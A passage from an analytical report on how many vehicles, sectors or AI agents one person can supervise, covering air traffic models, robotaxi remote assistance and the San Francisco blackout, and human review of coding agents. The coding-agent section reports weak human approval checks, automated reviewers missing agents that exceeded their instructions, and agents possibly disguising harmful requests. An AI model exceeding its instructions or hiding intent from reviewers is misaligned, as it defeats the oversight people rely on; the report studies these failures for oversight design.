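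He also used the model to clean the data, dropping any sector-day on which the peak exceeded the model's capacity by more than four aircraft. He reasoned that these were terminal or oceanic sectors with extra staff or special airspace designs. This may also have removed some ordinary sectors where the model was badly wrong.

Welch took the 80% limit from D. K. Schmidt rather than from these records. Schmidt reported in 1978 that controllers handling simulated traffic reached their limit when they spent about 80% of their time on control tasks. The fit can't test this number, because changing it would change the fitted values in the same proportion and leave every sector's capacity the same. With a limit of 70%, the handoff time would be 2.8 seconds instead of 3.2, the recurring time 14.9 seconds instead of 17, and the loss of separation 1.66 miles instead of 1.9.

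Only independent measurements of the task times could break this tie. If someone timed controllers and found that handoffs took 3.2 seconds and recurring tasks took 17 seconds, the choice of limit would affect capacity. In the example without conflicts, capacity would be 25.0 aircraft at an 80% limit and 21.9 at a 70% limit.

Managers were already using Monitor Alert to limit traffic in 2007, so a low peak in the records may reflect the limits rather than how much traffic the controllers could have handled. Welch acknowledges this but thinks the effect is small, because managers could adjust the limits, large sectors seldom filled up, and the limits for very small sectors were too high to restrict traffic. Yet he suspects the effect explains why a model based only on handoffs fitted the records slightly better than one based only on recurring work, even though recurring work is by far the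 largest load in his full model.

A peak also shows only how much traffic controllers got through, perhaps with difficulty, and most peaks are short. One busy New York sector had a Monitor Alert limit of 15 aircraft, and Welch's model gave it a capacity of 18. The sector reached 18 on 1 July 2007, for 36 seconds. Welch describes his capacities as what an experienced team could handle in a short burst under favourable conditions, so converting them into an hourly limit would be a mistake. An average of 17.5 aircraft with a crossing time of 872 seconds works out at 72 an hour, far above the 33 to 50 declared for the Maastricht sectors. The sectors differ, but part of the gap is surely because controllers can handle more traffic for a minute than they can sustain for an hour.

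### Who timed the tasks?

The research organisation MITRE built a model for the FAA that, like CAPAN, adds up standard task times. MITRE originally intended it to estimate sector capacity, and the FAA later adapted it to estimate how many controllers sectors need. The Transportation Research Board, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the model at the FAA's request in *Air Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* (2010).

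The model covers nine tasks of the lead controller, the one who talks to the pilots. The Transportation Research Board's chapter on task times, *Task Load Model* (2010), lists 17.4 seconds for an aircraft entering the sector: 1.5 to identify it, 6.4 to plan its route through and 9.5 for the pilot's call and the handoff. An aircraft leaving takes 14.0 seconds, mostly to tell the pilot to change frequency.

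The total is 31.4 seconds, about ten times Welch's handoff time. His assumed 80% limit can't explain the difference, because even a 100% limit would raise his figure only to 4 seconds. Two controllers also seem unlikely to complete both handoffs, with their radio calls, in 3.2 seconds. Several combinations of values fit Welch's records almost as well as the best one, but their handoff times range only from 1.6 to 5.8 seconds.

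The models agree much more closely on the total work per aircraft. The FAA's observers measured 36 seconds, and Flynn and colleagues allow 43 for routine work. Welch's model gives about 40 seconds of the controllers' time per crossing in an average sector at capacity, if 80% is the right limit. The fitted total may be roughly right but count as recurring work some of what controllers do when aircraft enter and leave. If so, Welch has underestimated the benefit of automating handoffs.

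MITRE's task times can't settle this, because MITRE didn't get them by observing controllers. It calculated most of them by breaking the work into syllables, keystrokes and glances and giving each a standard duration. Experts supplied the rest. The review committee objected that this method is meant for work that researchers can't easily observe, whereas they can observe controllers on the job and in simulators. It concluded that there was no way to know whether the task times were valid.

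The only check against measurements came from an FAA experiment designed for other purposes:

| Action | MITRE's time | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking a syllable | 0.150 seconds | 0.187 seconds |
| Pressing a key | 0.280 seconds | 0.247 seconds |
| Looking at one spot | 0.500 seconds | 0.542 seconds |

The committee describes MITRE's times as 10 to 20% too low, but its keystroke time was 13% too high. The experts MITRE consulted thought the speaking times were too long, while the experiment suggests they were too short. Such errors matter when a limit depends on total task time. If all the task times were 20% too short, a controller modeled as 70% busy would actually be busy 87.5% of the time.

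Adding up the times is also a problem because controllers sometimes do two things at once and may work faster under pressure. The committee said that MITRE hadn't shown how much this affects the results. The same criticism applies to CAPAN and the FAA's stopwatch rule, which also add up fixed times.

The committee considered the model a clear improvement on counting aircraft, because it accounts for climbs, conflicts and delays, and thought its tasks were adequate for estimating sector capacity. The committee was much more critical of the staffing estimates. The model assumes that a second controller is present once the lead controller's tasks exceed about 600 seconds in 15 minutes, but it leaves out everything the second controller does. The Transportation Research Board recommended observing and timing both controllers, alone and as a team.

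### Staffing, weather and the limit itself

A sector can have delays for reasons other than its controllers' workload. Payne distinguishes a sector's declared capacity, which an air traffic service reviews perhaps once a year or once a season, from its operational capacity on the day. Storms, broken equipment or a lack of staff can reduce the operational capacity while the declared capacity stays the same.

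Services combine sectors when traffic is light and split them again as it builds up. Each extra sector needs its own controllers, so a staff shortage can prevent a split. The larger sector in the example above can take 19.5 aircraft. If a supervisor splits it into an upper and a lower half, Welch's equation gives each half 16.8, or 33.6 together. Splitting it side by side gives only 31.7, because aircraft cross each half in half the time and need more handoffs. Twice the staff can therefore handle 62 to 72% more traffic. If the second team is missing, the sector stays whole, and flights that would have fitted after a split have to wait. That delay counts against the same airspace as before, although the cause is staffing.

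Bad weather can reduce a sector's capacity even when every position is staffed. If a storm blocks half of the combined sector and the crossing time doesn't change, the sector's capacity falls from 19.5 to 16.8 because the aircraft are closer together. The lower figure doesn't include the extra work of steering aircraft around the storm. Faster software might help with this work, but it can't reopen the blocked airspace.

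The workload limit causes delays when the weather is good, all sectors are open and demand still exceeds what controllers can safely handle. Handling aircraft faster would directly reduce these delays. It could also ease a staff shortage by letting one team handle more of the traffic in a combined sector.

In practice the causes are hard to separate, because the number of controllers a service thinks it needs may also come from a model. The American controllers' union, NATCA (2025), says the FAA is about 3,800 controllers short. It rejected a 2025 National Academies report on staffing because the report relied on a staffing model that the union blames for the shortage. The union has an interest in more hiring, but if a model does underestimate how many controllers a centre needs, the centre can be fully staffed on paper and still have nobody to open the second sector when traffic builds up.

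## How many vehicles one person can supervise

A person can supervise several vehicles only if each of them can manage for a while without her. The number she can supervise effectively, her *fan-out*, depends on two times. *Neglect time* is how long a vehicle performs acceptably on its own. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to bring its performance back up. The basic formula is:

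fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each robot can run alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's time. During those 90 seconds, she can attend to six other robots for 15 seconds each, then return to the first just as it needs her again. Her fan-out is 90 / 15 + 1 = 7. This schedule keeps her busy every second and works only if the robots need her strictly in turn.

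*Fan-out*, an early paper on the idea by Olsen and Wood, uses a slightly different formula. It divides a robot's *activity time*, the time it makes progress after a command, by the interaction time. If the robots in the example stand still while the operator deals with them, the activity time is 90 seconds and the fan-out is 90 / 15 = 6, because only six of her seven robots are moving at any moment. If they keep moving, the activity time is 105 seconds and the fan-out is 7 again. When someone steers a car, the neglect time is almost zero and the car moves the whole time she is steering, so the fan-out is about 1.

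Neglect time is hard to measure because it depends on the operator as well as the machine. A robot that could run alone for ten minutes saves its operator little work if she checks on it every two minutes. Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random, gave them random goals and timed how long they ran before arriving or getting stuck. Videos of people using the robots showed that these times were too long. Operators often stepped in early, when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, or gave it only short trips because they didn't trust it with long ones.

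Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, getting reacquainted with that robot's situation, solving its problem and giving the command. They expect the first two parts to take longer as the number of robots grows. If an operator's interaction time rises from 15 seconds with one robot to 20 seconds per robot with several, her fan-out falls from 7 to 5.5.

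### Correcting for waiting

In practice, vehicles often have to wait for the operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) distinguish three kinds of waiting in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a paper on unmanned aircraft. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one. It may wait because she hasn't noticed that it needs help, which they call a loss of situation awareness. After she turns to it, it also waits while she works out what to do.

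The wait while she works out what to do is already part of the interaction time, so they add only the other two:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of added waiting, the example becomes 90 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 4. Waiting also changes which improvements are worth making:

| Change to the invented example | Fan-out without waiting | Fan-out with 15 seconds of waiting |
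|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 |
| Neglect time doubled to 180 seconds | 13 | 7 |
| Interaction time halved to 7.5 seconds | 13 | 5 |

Without waiting, a more independent robot and a faster control screen are equally good. With waiting, the more independent robot is better, because a faster screen does nothing for an operator who hasn't noticed the problem. (The table assumes that the wait stays at 15 seconds after each change.)

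The correction makes most sense when the operator hasn't noticed a problem, since she is losing time she could have spent helping. It is harder to justify for queues. A vehicle queues because she is working on another one, and the formula has already counted that work. With four vehicles and 15 seconds of queueing each, she would be busy for only 60 seconds in every 120. She could take on more vehicles if they could tolerate longer waits.

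The wait also depends on the number of vehicles, which the formula is supposed to predict. In a standard queueing model with random timing, vehicles with the times in the example would wait 8 seconds on average if the operator had four and 24 seconds if she had seven. A wait measured with one number of vehicles therefore can't simply be used to predict how she would cope with another. Cummings and Mitchell say their formula is meant to set an upper limit, not to predict exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

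### Twelve people and four aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulator. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four unmanned aircraft on missions to destroy targets at set times. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes. The operators watched their progress, changed the plans when something unexpected happened and answered questions from a simulated commander. Each operator did two 30-minute sessions, an easier one with seven events that required replanning and a harder one with 13.

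The operators had one of four kinds of help with the schedule, with three people assigned to each:

- **Manual:** a table of times and targets in text.
- **Passive:** the same information as a coloured timeline.
- **Active:** the timeline, plus warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them.
- **Superactive:** the timeline, with the computer arming and firing the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

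Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. With the waits from the harder session, the corrected formula gave a fan-out 36% to 67% lower than the basic one, depending on the kind of help. The drop was smallest for the superactive version, whose operators handled weapons only by exception but still had to change routes and notice when a plan had gone wrong.

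Operators with the active version struggled most. They became absorbed in fixing the busy periods the computer predicted, repeatedly asked for schedule changes, and lost track of aircraft that needed immediate help. The suggestions sometimes removed one conflict and created another. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that these operators weren't effectively controlling even the four aircraft they had.

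The finding that people miss problems is more convincing than the percentages. With only three people per version, one unusually slow operator could change a result a lot, and Cummings and Mitchell warn that the small sample limits how far the results apply elsewhere. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time. More importantly, because every operator always had four aircraft, the experiment can't show whether operators would fail at the number the formula gives. It only shows how that number changes when waiting time is added.

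The software counted a problem as unnoticed whenever an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing else. As is usual with activity logs, this measure didn't distinguish silent thinking from inattention.

### What an average can't show

Both versions of the formula use average times and treat the vehicles as identical and independent. If all seven robots in the first example lose their satellite signal at once, and the operator needs 15 seconds for each, the last one waits 90 seconds for help. Her fan-out is still 7 on average, but that wait could be dangerous if the last robot is standing on a level crossing.

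When the robots differ, each one's share of the operator's time has to be calculated separately and the shares added together. A robot that runs alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention takes up one-seventh of her time, while one that runs for 30 seconds and then needs 30 takes up half. She could handle one of the more demanding robots and three of the easier ones, which would keep her busy 93% of the time. A fourth easier robot would bring the total to 107%, more time than she has.

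Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure how long operators need to reorient themselves when they switch between vehicles. Their software recorded when an operator selected an aircraft, but not when she understood its situation, so their interaction times include this switching time. Measuring interaction time with only one vehicle per operator will leave out most of the switching time.

Finally, some vehicles can't wait long for help. If a vehicle becomes dangerous unless it gets help within 10 seconds, and the operator needs 15 seconds to help each one, then two vehicles are too many, because both could need help at once. One person can be responsible for many such vehicles only if the vehicles can make themselves safe without the operator's help. Even that may not be enough, since a car that stops safely for its passenger can still block an ambulance.

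### Advising a car and driving it

Robotaxi companies now let one person help many cars, mostly by advising them. In *remote assistance*, a person answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software still drives. In *remote driving*, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. A remote driver has to watch one car continuously, so her fan-out is about 1, the same as if she were behind the wheel. She also needs a fast connection, because the video she reacts to is delayed.

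In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice. It said a truck that gets no answer will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also said their staff don't drive the vehicles.

Tesla's letter describes an exception that lets its staff drive a car directly, at up to 10 miles an hour, when every other option has failed, for example to move it out of a dangerous position. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

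Advice can still cause harm, although all the companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous suggestions. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on their answers, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was out. The investigators found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo told Markey that it measures its remote staff's correctness as well as their handling time, so it should notice if they get faster by being less careful.

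### Three thousand cars, seventy people

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the most useful staffing figures any of these companies has published. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent.

This isn't a fan-out of 43, because Waymo's agents answer individual requests rather than supervising a fixed group of cars or watching them continuously. When a car sends a request, the software assigns it to a free agent certified for that kind of request, and the agent returns to the pool afterwards. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean. The 70 also include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing, and some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any moment.

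With 3,000 cars and 70 agents, there are about 43 cars per agent, but the agents' workload depends on how many cars need a person at the same time. If 1% of the cars need an agent at once, 30 agents are busy and 40 are free. If 5% do, all 70 agents are busy and another 80 cars are waiting.

Under the fan-out formula, an agent who spent 30 seconds (an invented figure) on each request would be constantly busy with 43 cars if each needed her about every 21 minutes. They would have to need her less often to leave her some slack. Nobody outside Waymo can check how often its cars need help, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene.

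Waymo kept confidential both the total number of requests its cars make and the number that need a person. It argued that the total isn't material, because the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. That is a reasonable objection to judging the cars' driving by the total, but a staffing limit depends on the requests that do need a person. Waymo did say that requests per mile have fallen materially over time.

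Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting round unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share has since fallen to about 6%. These shares don't show whether operators have less work overall or whether other kinds of request have replaced those about obstacles.

The letters also describe very different working conditions. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work just under seven hours, with a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. There are no federal standards for this work, according to Markey's office, so each company sets its own rules on shifts, breaks and how many vehicles its staff may support.

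Zoox said it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they get too busy, it can bring in more staff, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. The last option works like the slots that keep aircraft on the ground when a sector is full. It protects staff from further requests, as long as the company acts before the cars already on the road need help.

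### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human agent that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

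Waymo (2026) gave the state's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. The first signals went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stayed at intersections, waiting for confirmation. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the Commission's definition of a car that couldn't proceed without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion, rather than dark signals or slow answers, caused some of the stops. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports in a summary that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but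 it probably counted stops as cars.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. At a hearing in March, Waymo blamed the slow hotline, too, on the surge in requests from its cars.

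The city received most of its reports of problem cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so stopping rides didn't clear the streets immediately. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move them in a particular order. He suggested that this is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. The fan-out formula makes the same assumption.

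The published numbers don't fully explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed an agent for 30 seconds, the total would have been about 58 hours of work. Seventy agents could do 64 hours of work between 5 p.m. and 5:55 p.m., so they could just about have handled all 7,000 requests in that period. The figure of 70 dates from two months later, and agents also had cars in other cities to help. Even so, something else must have contributed to the backlog. Perhaps each request took much longer than usual, traffic jams produced many other requests, or only a few agents were on duty or certified to handle this kind of request. Waymo's accounts give neither the number of requests nor the number of agents working that day.

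Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are connected, though, because the software determined how often the cars needed a person. Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, said the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

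Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should let its staff react sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout so that cars there send fewer requests, which lengthens the neglect time in the formula. Marking a region this way also removes some of the checks that Waymo added as a precaution when its fleet was small, so it is only safe if the cars can handle dark intersections well enough on their own.

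Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo has roughly 4,000 cars and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. For 70 agents to support 20,000 cars with the same workload as they had with 3,000, each car would have to take up 85% less of their time. Better software might achieve that on an ordinary day, but in a blackout the cars in the affected area will still tend to need help at the same time, and there could be several times as many of them.

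## How fast people can review the work of AI agents

Coding agents, which are AI programs that write software and run commands on a developer's computer, also stop to ask people for help. Making an agent wait rarely endangers anyone. But a developer can clear a queue of requests in seconds by approving them unread, so a high count of finished work doesn't show that anyone reviewed it.

### From request to decision

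Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent wants to download a package from the internet. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how its agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, which limits the folders it can change and whether it can reach the network. The request then goes through these steps:

1. Software checks the command against the sandbox and the user's rules. If they allow it, the command runs and takes no human time.
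2. If they don't, the agent stops and displays a prompt. It waits until the developer notices.
3. She recalls what this agent was doing, reads the command, works out its effects and compares them with what she asked for.
4. She refuses, approves the action once, or approves that type of action for the rest of the session.

Step 2 delays the agent but takes none of her time. Almost all her handling time is in step 3, and it can vary enormously. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands rather than their effects. Its example is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. She can read the prompt in two seconds, but reading the script might take ten minutes.

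The finished code usually needs a second review. The developer submits it as a *pull request*, a proposed change to the shared code. A colleague picks it up, reads it and may comment. The developer then revises it until someone merges it into the shared code or closes the request.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. Not all of this is due to AI. The paper's main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase, which is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

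The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The table converts these shares into numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025. It is a rough calculation, not a published result.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
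|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

He and colleagues say that the load per reviewer doubled, but they divide all pull requests by the number of reviewers, including the many that no longer reached a reviewer. On the figures in the table, each reviewer looked at about 1.6 times as many pull requests as before. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and silently approved roughly twice as many as before. A silent approval can follow a careful review, since a good change may need no comment, but it seems unlikely that all the extra ones did.

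Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision. These elapsed times include nights and waiting for replies, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading, so they can't be used as the handling time in the throughput formula.

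Thorough review did get slower. Among merged pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 in 2026. The company kept up mainly by escalating a smaller share to human reviewers, as automated reviewers came to cover 84% of pull requests.

The pattern in public code is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed the AI projects of 224 organisations and found that pull requests with signs of AI use typically had a human review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than others. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

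### What flat revert rates can show

The company's merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. This is decent evidence that AI didn't produce a large number of changes so broken that people soon had to remove them.

The study by He and colleagues is much weaker evidence that quality held up. They estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer submitted 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts. Reverts therefore fall by about a fifth as a share of pull requests, while their number rises by 40%. The revert count also doesn't link each revert to the change it undid, so it can't show whether AI-written code was reverted more often.

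A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault and choose to undo the change rather than patch it. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes by the same developer in the same part of the code within a week. These were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-authored changes, but new features were 4.8 points more common too, so the developers were probably just busier. None of these measures would detect a security hole that nobody has found, or code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, 65% of whom had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain.

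### Approving 97% of requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Either figure could mean that nearly all the requests were fine or that people weren't reading them.

Two developers can have the same approval rate even if only one of them reviews carefully. Suppose each gets 1,000 requests, 30 of them dangerous, and approves 970. One reads everything and refuses exactly the 30 dangerous ones. The other refuses 30 at random, and only about one of those is dangerous. A researcher could tell them apart by planting 100 requests that look dangerous but do nothing. The first developer should catch nearly all of them and the second about three. The researcher also needs to count refusals of safe requests,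 because someone who refuses everything would catch every planted one.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 people (13.6%) refused it. People caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

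The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since people who click quickly see more of them. Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and doesn't report how many safe requests the testers refused. Still, 13.6% is so low that the 97% approval rate isn't evidence of careful review.

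In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers similarly said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Although 83% thought agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. The researchers measured workload with their own questions rather than an established scale such as the TLX.

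According to Anthropic, 62% of users have avoided permission prompts by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands or using a mode that skips permission checks. About 43% of active command-line users have a broad rule, such as one that allows any command starting with "python", which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. The official escalation rate then no longer matches how often these users see a prompt.

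### Four ways to shorten the queue

| Remedy | Escalation rate | Handling time | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Falls to the share sampled | Unchanged per case | Any error outside the sample |
| Grouping requests | Falls, with one decision for many actions | Longer per decision, usually shorter in total | Actions that the plan hides or the agent adds later |
| Ranking by risk | Falls only if low-risk cases skip review | Probably longer per case | Dangerous actions that look routine |
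| Automated first review | Falls sharply | Probably longer per case | Actions that the software wrongly accepts |

Sampling works best for measuring the error rate. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen actions and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But 10,000 actions could still include nearly 100 errors, and she would have stopped none of them. Sampling alone is therefore suitable only for actions that someone can undo later.

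Grouping approval requests saves the time a reviewer spends recalling what each agent was doing. For example, the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of its pull request (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 2026). Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, so they evidently pay more attention to plans. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, though. A plan to "clean up old branches" also doesn't show which branches the agent will delete.

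Users can also write rules in advance to cover whole classes of action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The rules people wrote blocked fewer unauthorized actions than either approving each action or an automated reviewer did.

**Automated first review** cuts the human work most. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex. The sandbox allowed 9,280. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three. If each request took a person 20 seconds (an invented figure), reviewing all 720 would take four hours, while reviewing the three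 that reached the user would take one minute.

The drawback is that the automated reviewer misses some errors. Anthropic's earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the cases it missed, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. The true miss rate could be higher, because Anthropic collected these cases from actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, which leaves out any that nobody noticed.

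Giving the reviewer better information may help. The automated approver in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) evaluates both a command's text and a report of what the command did, which should make a script like "setup.py" easier to assess. Asking a person to check everything the software approves would help much less if that person were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with its software for high-stakes infrastructure, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intent could make a request look harmless.

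Faster approval of actions also creates more code to review. Anthropic says business customers who use its automated reviewer submit about 25% more pull requests. They may already have been busier developers, but any increase the tool did cause gives their colleagues more to review.

### Ranking alerts on a submarine

**Ranking by risk** sends the most dangerous cases to a person first. If she eventually reviews everything, this changes only the order. It saves work when cases below some risk threshold skip review, which requires deciding where to set the threshold.

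*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) suggests that how fast people can review an AI agent's work should depend on how busy they are. The paper proposes software for submarines and reports no experiment. Under the proposal, a technician who already operates the combat systems would also watch for cyberattacks on nearly a thousand networked devices. An alert about a real intrusion might appear beside a warning about outdated printer software, and some alerts never clear, so she may learn to ignore them all. Security teams on land have similar trouble. The paper cites a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them.

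The proposed software would infer the crew's load from the submarine's own data, without ratings, second tasks or body sensors. It would count load as high if there were more than 15 nearby vessels, three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, or a weapon powered up. These rules measure what this report calls taskload, and they describe the whole room rather than the technician. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the rules still need calibration.

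For each alert, the software would handle it automatically, show her the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, ask her to check all of the reasoning, or pass the alert to experts on shore if the submarine can communicate. The first option lowers the escalation rate and the second lowers the handling time. Fewer low-value alerts would reach her when she is busy, but the threshold for alerting her would drop again when outside connections make an attack more likely. The software would also keep a record of everything it hid and regularly send her some cases it could have handled itself, so that she doesn't get used to accepting its judgement.

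An attacker who could make the crew look busy might get the software to hide an alert. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals for this reason, including how fast the display changes, but elsewhere they list as an input the volume of alerts, which an attacker could probably raise. They also present their central claim, that the submarine's data can predict how well people review, as a hypothesis. Planted alerts could test it. If the technician catches just as many when the software rates her load as high, that rating is not a reason to hide alerts from her.

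## Automation that responds to the operator's measured workload

The proposed submarine software would change what it shows a technician whenever it rates the crew as busy. This is a form of *adaptive automation*, which takes on or gives back tasks according to the operator's state or the situation. If software could detect that an air traffic controller was close to overload and take over some of her work in time, a service might not need to keep so much of her capacity in reserve.

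### The control loop

Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, describe a loop of this kind for people who supervise several drones. It works much like a thermostat:

1. Sensors record the operator's body signals, and other instruments record the situation, such as the weather.
2. Software estimates her workload from these recordings.
3. It compares the estimate with an upper and a lower threshold.
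4. If the estimate is outside them, the software changes the level of automation, the schedule or the display, and with it her taskload.
5. The sensors measure her again, and the cycle repeats.

When the automation changes in response to measured workload, the operator has to notice the change and adjust to it. Planke and colleagues tested only the workload measurement, with five aerospace students and simulated drones, and they note that most studies go no further than measurement.

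### What the designer has to choose

*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) describes three kinds of trigger that designers can choose between: events that usually make people busy, a drop in the operator's performance, and the operator's body signals.

The next choice is which work to change. Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues list four options in *The Crew Workload Manager*: putting off less urgent tasks, simplifying the display, taking over a whole task, and helping with part of one. Taking over a task usually saves the most work, but the operator then has to know that the automation is doing it.

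The designer also has to decide when the software should stop helping. Suppose a controller's workload index is 70 without help and 50 with it, and the software helps whenever the index is above 60. When the help comes on, the index falls to 50, so the help goes off and the index returns to 70. The display keeps changing even though the traffic is constant. Two thresholds would prevent this. If help starts above 65 and stops below 45, it stays on at this level of traffic. When the traffic eases enough for the index to fall below 45 with help, the index will be below 65 without help, so the help won't come straight back. The gap between the thresholds has to be at least as large as the effect of the help, which is 20 points here. The software could instead wait a fixed time before each switch.

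Finally, designers must decide who has the authority to make the change. If the software acts alone, the operator can't refuse help she doesn't want, but if it asks first, she has another decision to make when she is busiest. Dorneich and colleagues built a prototype that leaves the change to people. It shows two pilots each other's workload, estimated from brain and heart signals, and alerts them when one is much busier than the other or both are overloaded. The pilots then decide whether to swap tasks. The researchers hoped pilots would accept a warning of overload more easily from a neutral display than from a colleague. They were still evaluating the prototype when they published the design.

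### Twelve student controllers in Toulouse

Aricò and colleagues tested software that used EEG from nine electrodes to measure workload and adjusted the automation on its own. The participants were twelve student controllers finishing three years of training at ENAC, the French civil aviation school.

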